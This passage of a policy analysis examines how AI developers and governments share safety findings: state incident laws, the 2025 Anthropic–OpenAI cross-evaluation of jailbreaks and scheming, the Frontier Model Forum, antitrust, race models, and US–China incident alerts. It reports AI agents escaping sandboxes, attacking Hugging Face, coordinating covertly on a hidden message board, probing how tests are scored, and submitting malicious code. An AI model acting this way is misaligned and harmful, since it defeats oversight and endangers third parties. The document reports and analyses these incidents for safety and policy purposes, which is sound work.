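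The institute's reviewers did credit Z.ai with building some safety research into its products, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But they thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected government regulation, and criticised the companies for waiting for official guidance. If that is right, Chinese developers respond more to *v* than to *b*, and someone who wants them to adopt a technique may do better to persuade a Chinese standards committee than the companies themselves. DeepSeek's policy and MiniMax's restrictions on M4 came after the assessment, and it is too early to know how strictly either company will apply them.

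### How laws change the calculation

Several American states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

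These fines are small compared with the cost of a long delay. If regulators have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, a $1 million fine adds only $500,000 to *v*. That is enough to justify a couple of weeks' work on a check of the training code, but not postponing a product for a month, which could cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue up to about $42 million. A lawsuit or bad publicity could add to the penalty. The Illinois audits should also make violations harder to hide, and if they raised the chance of detection to 90 per cent, the same fine would add $900,000.

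The state laws mostly require documents and reports, so they encourage companies to write down safety practices more directly than to follow them. California's law also allows fines for large developers that break their own safety frameworks, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise little. Regulators can't punish a company for crossing a threshold it never set, and the Future of Life Institute already complains that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

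California also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. This could help techniques from elsewhere spread, because a company that leaves out a common precaution may have to defend the omission. The institute found that five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests the laws had some effect, although several of these companies had frameworks before the laws existed.

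A Chinese developer with no American business has little reason to fear a fine from California or New York, but Chinese courts can create a similar incentive. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court on liability for generative AI. Under the opinion, a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault, and according to the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous. Under this rule, publishing a cheap and effective precaution could raise *v* for every developer, because a developer that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. The precaution could come from an American paper, although Chinese judges may give more weight to domestic standards.

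## Whether competing companies will share unpublished findings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, but they work under the same laws and have little reason to fear that a rival's safety tool is a foreign intelligence operation, so they should find it easier to share unpublished safety findings with each other than with a Chinese laboratory. If they still share little, national rivalry cannot be the only obstacle.

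### The 2025 joint evaluation

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misbehaviour, and they published the results in August. Each company ran its own internal tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested Anthropic's Claude models through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. Otherwise, OpenAI's testers had much the same access as any customer.

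| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping a secret password | Both scored perfectly, as did o3 |
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Slightly better than o3, and well ahead of OpenAI's other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without tools such as web browsing | Refused up to 70 per cent of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
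| Avoiding deception and scheming in staged scenarios | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than off |

OpenAI warns that these comparisons are not exact. In the test of conflicting instructions, for example, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Those prompts may miss Claude's weak points, so its good score may overstate how well it handles conflicting instructions. The automated grader also made mistakes, and once OpenAI accounted for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak test.

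Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found no extreme misalignment in any model. It rated o3 as better behaved than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, and this rating is more convincing because Anthropic had no commercial reason to favor a competitor's model. The other three OpenAI models did less well. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that they were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

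It is less clear that either company changed anything as a result. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released in early August, was much better at resisting misuse and less prone to sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). But it credited the improved resistance to misuse partly to its own training technique, and said Anthropic's findings broadly matched work it was already doing. GPT-5 also came out only weeks after the tests, which left little time for changes. OpenAI valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, but did not attribute any particular fix to them.

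Commercial rivalry affected the same access that the testers used. On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

### The agreement that the companies did not conclude

In September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the proposed terms, which the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier that year. Each company would run tests through the other's API to look for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. The agreement would cover commercial models but not unreleased ones, and each company would promise not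 to keep the other's data.

OpenAI and Anthropic never concluded their agreement to test each other's AI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes coverage saying that it was "abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan, an investment writer, guesses that the companies may have worried about distillation, legal liability, or exposing secrets.

Fear of exposing secrets is the least convincing of these explanations, because the agreement covered only models that any customer could already study. Distillation is a more serious worry. The ban on keeping data would have addressed it in theory, but neither company could easily have checked that the other had deleted everything.

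Liability could deter a company even if it trusted its rival. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk, who had proposed similar cross-testing, as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it. An injured customer could use the written warning in court as evidence that the company had known of the danger.

Suppose a rival's testers would find ten faults in a company's model. The company could fix eight of them cheaply, saving 1 in expected losses on each. The other two would take months to fix, and releasing the model with a written warning on file would add 5 per fault to the damages the company expects to pay. It would gain 8 and lose 10, so it should refuse the tests, even though its customers would lose the eight repairs. If the law limited the extra damages to 2 per fault, the company would lose only 4 and should accept. But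 lower damages would give it less reason to fix the remaining two faults.

Excluding unreleased models would also have made the agreement less useful. A rival could have reported a fault only after customers were exposed to it, and could not have examined models that a company used only internally.

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, and the report does not mention any finding that the companies had exchanged. Lehane's statement is therefore good evidence that the companies were in contact, but not that they were sharing findings.

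Lehane compared the effort to airlines helping each other on safety, but AI companies have no arrangement as well established as the voluntary reporting programmes that American airlines can use. The aviation regulator takes part in those programmes, and they protect many of the people who report mistakes from punishment.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already has a longer-lasting arrangement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement that allows them to share three kinds of information.

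| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, or attempts to corrupt a model's training data |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, and signs that an attack is under way |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

Safety training methods do not fit neatly into these categories. Under the agreement, a laboratory could more easily report a jailbreak than explain an unpublished way of training a model to be honest.

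The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all meant to make AI safer or more secure. For example, a recipient could use a competitor's collection of jailbreaks to improve its own safeguards, but not to make its chatbot more popular. Companies should therefore expect to lose less by sharing information that makes a rival more capable. But the limit is hard to enforce, because the company sharing the information cannot watch the recipient train its models. One online commenter, in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum will enforce it.

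The same commenter sees an advantage in a private channel, because a laboratory's lawyers and press officers may let researchers tell other laboratories about an alarming result that they would not want the public to read. The Forum has also used the channel to warn researchers at other member companies about findings before they became public, including jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

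Members have used the agreement, but few details are public. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, the Forum said members had exchanged jailbreak collections and "enhanced safety protocols", among other things. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on *dual-use* prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not say how many findings the companies had exchanged, which faults they had fixed or how long the repairs took. Industry funds the Forum, so its general praise for the arrangement is weak evidence.

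Both statements came before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so they can't show whether members used the channel to warn each other about such accidents. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public disclosure, but Google may have told the other members about its May incidents before it confirmed them publicly in September.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may cooperate more readily against outsiders than on faults in their own models. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary for businesses that buy AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing methods of detecting Chinese distillation through the Forum. Each company gains directly from stopping distillation and can help without admitting a mistake of its own.

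The Forum says that companies share less if they fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns that they will hold back if telling a competitor about a problem triggers a duty to report it to the government. The Forum's members would benefit from narrower reporting rules, but the problem could be real, because a company could avoid having to report an anomaly by not discussing it.

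The agreement leaves out several important developers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the successor to xAI, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies but has not named them. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information both antitrust and export control law allow them to share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). American companies that wanted to warn a Chinese developer privately would have to consider export rules as well as antitrust law.

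### Why a warning differs from a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

If OpenAI tells Anthropic about a jailbreak, both companies can fix the fault and still decide independently what to sell, when and at what price, so customers get a safer product and lose nothing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

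If the two companies instead agreed that neither would release a better model before January, customers would have to wait, and neither company would need to fear being overtaken by the other. Such an agreement might be illegal even if the companies had a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to protect public safety. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

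Competitors can also use cooperation on safety to avoid spending on it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled that year. AI laboratories could abuse a pact in a similar way if each promised not to adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

Some agreements fall between a warning and a slowdown. For example, companies could agree not to release a model until it passes a shared safety test. This could be a useful standard, or a way to keep out a smaller competitor that cannot afford the test. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate releases as ordinary safety cooperation or as needing special protection. One answer it offered was that existing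 antitrust principles can identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant exchanging technical information and Amodei meant coordinating the pace of development. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, which made that distinction less clear.

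A commentary published by Just Security calls fear of antitrust law "a central factor" in the companies' reluctance to cooperate, though it acknowledges competition and personal rivalries may also matter. Antitrust law is a good explanation for reluctance to agree on a slowdown, but a weaker one for failing to report vulnerabilities, since the joint evaluation and the Forum's agreement both went ahead without an exemption. Uncertainty can still discourage lawful cooperation, because a company that loses a private antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

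### The lawsuit and the proposed exemption

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent a larger class of customers and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

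Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also argues that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating. It doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are false.

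The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement, not just similar behaviour. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. A company may legally do this for its own reasons, and OpenAI had a good reason because its agents had escaped a test environment again. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which American law generally protects even when competitors ask together.

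No ruling on the plaintiffs' claims was publicly known as of early December 2026. The suit could discourage openness even if it fails. Executives who see their public statements quoted in a complaint may say less about cooperation, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the cooperation is useful.

Congress was already considering an exemption when the consumers sued. The Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. The Reporter's *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage* says that it would let developers work together on:

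- theft, distillation and misuse of American models by foreign adversaries;
- vulnerabilities in AI systems, and attacks on them;
- chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats that AI makes worse;
- loss of control over advanced AI systems.

Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal under the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) says that companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill says that companies could coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" as well as exchange information, and that courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the security risks. The bill would therefore give some protection to short, targeted slowdowns.

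Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) published supporters' arguments for the bill, including one from Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument for a narrow exemption even if antitrust law already permits most warnings, because companies could no longer cite legal risk as their reason for silence.

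According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration objected that large companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. That objection is much weaker against a law that covers only warnings about vulnerabilities.

In early December, it was unclear whether the Schiff-Banks exemption would become law. Bloomberg reported on 15 September, citing a person familiar with the matter, that lawmakers had added the exemption bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, which leaves open whether it was still in the bill. The House Armed Services Committee released the final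 text of the defence bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Early coverage does not show whether the exemption survived, and releasing the text did not make the bill law.

### How to tell whether an exchange works

The Forum could publish useful figures without revealing any vulnerabilities. It could report how many findings members received, how many were new to the recipient, and how many led to a fix. It could also report the usual time from discovery to warning and from warning to repair.

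Suppose members sent 40 findings in a year, and the recipients already knew of 22 and fixed 12 of the other 18. Counting all 40 exchanges would overstate the benefit, because at most 12 of them made anyone safer. If the recipients took an average of 20 days to fix these faults, and would otherwise have taken 90 days to find and fix them, the exchange removed the faults 70 days earlier on average. The 90 days would have to be an estimate, perhaps based on how long companies take to find similar faults by themselves.

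Companies can already share findings by publishing them, so a private channel is useful only if it delivers warnings sooner or carries details that a company would never publish.

Companies could inflate the number of fixes by counting trivial ones, so the company that reported a fault should repeat its original test after the repair. For a released model, this requires only API access, which OpenAI's testers already had in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could start by repeating their 2025 tests on current models. Better scores would not prove that the exchange had helped, since both companies were already working on many of the same problems. But if a model still had a fault that the other company reported in 2025, then reporting it had not been enough to get it fixed.

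## Whether secrecy reduces danger or blocks safety work

Companies mostly keep findings from each other for commercial and legal reasons. Governments have another reason, because a rival who learns how close the race is may take more risks. Two mathematical models support this argument, but only for secrecy about *capabilities*, meaning what a developer's AI can do. A developer can also hide a *failure*, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox, and others may then have the same fault without knowing it. If it hides a *safety method*, such as a better way to contain agents, others have to invent their own or go without.

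A report about a safety problem can also reveal a developer's capabilities. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it warned other developers about containment and showed them how capable its agents were.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

The best-known argument for keeping capabilities secret comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

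In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. At an enmity of 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

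Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *x* / (1 + *e*), which is half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the weaker one can work out that it will win by setting its safety level just over 0.1 below the leader's. Because losing is worth nothing to it, it gains from doing this whenever the leader's safety level is above 0.1. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster to 90 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

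Knowledge can also make the race safer. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5, the leader would know it could take every precaution and still win, and the risk would fall from 25 per cent to zero.

The overall effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close in skill. The figures below use Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

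| Enmity | *µ* | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the two high-enmity rows, knowing the rival's capability makes a disaster more likely. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When they also know the rival's, even a strong team becomes reckless if the rival is close in capability. In the two low-enmity rows, where skill also matters less, knowing the rival's capability reduces the risk.

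In the same model, sharing safety methods lowers the risk. Suppose a new method halves how much each unit of safety slows a team, so that the team's score becomes *x* − *s*/2. If both teams have the method, the effect is the same as doubling *µ*. At an enmity of 1, raising *µ* from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent if each team knows both teams' capabilities, and from 67 to 33 per cent if each knows only its own. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a safety improvement could backfire by leading states to stop waiting, but that can't happen here because both teams are already racing.

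### How luck changes the result

A better score always wins in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. The chance that the state with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the scores and *m* is how *decisive* the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the state in front wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10, and almost always if *m* is 100. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

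In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and *µ* is 1.44, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6, when luck matters little. Below that, luck matters more and the same knowledge makes the race safer. Two close rivals will give up nearly all their precautions if a tiny lead guarantees victory, but they have much less reason to do so if it only raises the leader's odds from 50 to 65 per cent.

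Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, as well as the winner's. This makes both states less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The AI race in 2026 looks more like this version, since models escaped at several developers that year, when no one had won the race.

Their historical examples suggest that secrecy can fuel an arms race or help avoid one. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Real evidence of Soviet capabilities might have prevented that race. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite started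 a race, and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme did not lead its rivals to build their own.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The missile example also fits poorly, because Khrushchev was bluffing and states in the model cannot lie.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so a government cannot use either model to decide whether to reveal what its country's best systems can do. Much of this information is already public, because competitors can test any AI system on the market. The remaining secrets concern unreleased systems, and a government that cannot see those systems may overestimate a rival's lead, as the Americans did in 1957.

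Neither model gives developers a reason to hide failures, because both assume that every team already knows how to be safe and what it would have to give up to do so. Real developers in 2026 did not know these things.

### What other developers could learn from the 2026 incidents

Investigators published enough about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents for other developers to check their own systems for similar faults. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A developer anywhere could respond by looking for places where its own test agents can leave each other messages. METR also found that the agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored more than trying to get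 the answers, so developers need to protect the scoring system too.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four break-ins. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A reader might conclude that developers should tell models the truth about their targets.

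The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that telling a model its target is real might not stop it from attacking. In one of the institute's own tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. This was a different incident from Anthropic's four, so the result does not prove that Anthropic misunderstood them. But it gives other developers a reason to test any explanation before they rely on it. The institute could run this test only because it had the model and the details of the scenario.

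Secrecy prevents developers from getting specific safety advice from outside experts. A developer that wants advice on stopping its agents from passing messages has to admit that they are passing messages. If it describes the problem only as "a containment issue", an outside expert can offer only general advice.

Outsiders also find it hard to test a repair. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A competitor can copy both ideas, but it cannot time OpenAI's shutdown or look for a forgotten connection. Such checks matter because one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access in September, after the company had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August. OpenAI then paused again.

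Those who share safety advice have a similar problem finding out whether a rival has adopted it. Even a model's published weights don't show whether its developer monitors outgoing network traffic during training. If American officials cannot see whether a rival acted on a warning, they cannot learn from experience whether the next one is worth sending.

### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can check some of what the public cannot see. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

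These terms are a reasonable compromise for readers who mainly want an independent judgement. They are less useful to a competitor that wants to fix the same fault, because the details it needs may be the ones the company considers confidential. The layout of a training system, for example, can be both a trade secret and the reason an agent escaped. Delays also matter, because the leading Chinese developers are only about three months behind.

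American readers may trust METR enough to accept that a redaction hides nothing important, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American evaluator that works inside an American company. Evaluators could reduce this problem by marking every redaction, giving its general subject and stating whether it affects their conclusions. Companies could also let evaluators send the redacted technical details privately to other developers whose systems have the same fault.

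### A warning about encryption without the evidence

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, with proofs that a computer can check. A panel of cryptographers examined the work and found that it did not break the American standards based on lattices. Chinese cryptographers could check the same proofs without trusting Anthropic, the panel or the American government.

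That week American officials also urged a faster switch to new encryption because of other discoveries, still unpublished, about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) on the cybersecurity news site The Record. American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

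There is good reason to keep an encryption weakness secret, because replacing encryption across a country takes years and an attacker who learned of the weakness might exploit it much sooner. The case for keeping the incident reports secret is weaker, because a developer can look for a hidden message board in days, and few criminals would benefit from knowing that OpenAI's agents had used one.

But without the details, Chinese officials and experts cannot tell how strong the evidence is, how soon an attack could become practical, or whether the weakness affects China's own encryption standards. Some may suspect that the United States wants China to switch to methods that American intelligence can break.

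Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the warning is sound. Changing quickly would mean a loss of 10 but, if the warning is sound, would prevent a loss of 100. The expected benefit of 20 exceeds the loss of 10, so they should change. Now suppose they also see a 10 per cent chance that the American replacement has a hidden weakness that would cause them a loss of 200. That adds an expected loss of 20, for a total of 30, so they should refuse the replacement. They could still act on the warning by using a Chinese replacement they trust, which would avoid the added loss.

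The United States could make its warning more believable without revealing the discoveries. If foreign officials saw American agencies spending heavily to replace their own encryption quickly, they would have better evidence than the announcement alone.

### The official talks between the United States and China

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first dedicated talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

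Presidents Trump and Xi again discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

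*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that China and the US had held their "first dialogue" on AI. The ministry meant the first within their trade consultations. That same day, before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Roytburg.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. But the next day, each government issued a statement announcing a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long with few details. China called the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence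 Dialogue".

In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover a direct alert channel and the sharing of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would transfer safety knowledge, but China's public summary did not mention it.

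As of 17 November, public materials did not say who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

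Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

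### What a notification would transfer

An alert could tell the other government that an incident had happened, which models were involved, and that nobody had intended an attack, which could be very valuable in the first few hours. OpenAI has said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might assume that American intelligence was responsible. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries would not need strategic trust to use such a system, and would only have to recognise that they share vulnerabilities.

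A brief alert would not explain how the agent got out, how to find the same fault or whether a repair had worked. Chinese developers would need logs, a technical report or a conversation with the engineers to learn this. The proposed threshold could also exclude some of the most useful warnings. For example, American laboratories could have learned from the escape of Alibaba's ROME agent, although it hardly threatened American national security.

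Governments also cannot report incidents they do not know about, and Anthropic took months to notice its own. Even then, California's law allows developers up to 15 days for most reports, which go to state authorities. An international alert would need a faster route from the company to the federal government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that he doubted the two governments would use the system effectively. The lack of any role for companies strengthens that doubt.

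Earlier channels between the American and Chinese governments have a poor record. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A direct line is useful only if somebody answers it, so the governments could test theirs with regular drills based on incidents that are already public.

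### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the argument about capabilities by repeating the race experiment in which participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They could show the rival's position to only some participants and vary how much luck decides the winner. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, seeing a close rival should do the most harm when luck matters least. Companies could add real-world evidence by publishing how long they tested each model before release, so that outsiders could see whether testing gets shorter after a competitor catches up.

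An experiment could test how much detail about a failure other developers need. Researchers could build a test environment with the same kind of fault as OpenAI's, then ask safety teams from several developers to find it. Some teams would receive one sentence saying that agents had escaped, others a redacted report, and the rest the full technical account. If the teams with one sentence did as well as those with the full account, keeping the details secret would do little harm. If only the full account helped, the notification system would need a technical annex to prevent repeat accidents.

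The encryption warning will be easier to judge once most users have switched to new methods and the discoveries are safe to publish. Cryptographers in China could then check whether the danger was real and whether the American advice was honest. If the advice was honest, Chinese officials would have a reason to act sooner on the next American warning that comes without proof.

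## Whether a recipient can check a tool for hidden vulnerabilities

A recipient that distrusts the sharer can examine what it receives. Written ideas are the easiest to check, followed by source code, compiled programs, trained models and chips. But even a written idea can hide a backdoor, and the best-known example was in a published American standard.

### A design with an unexplained number

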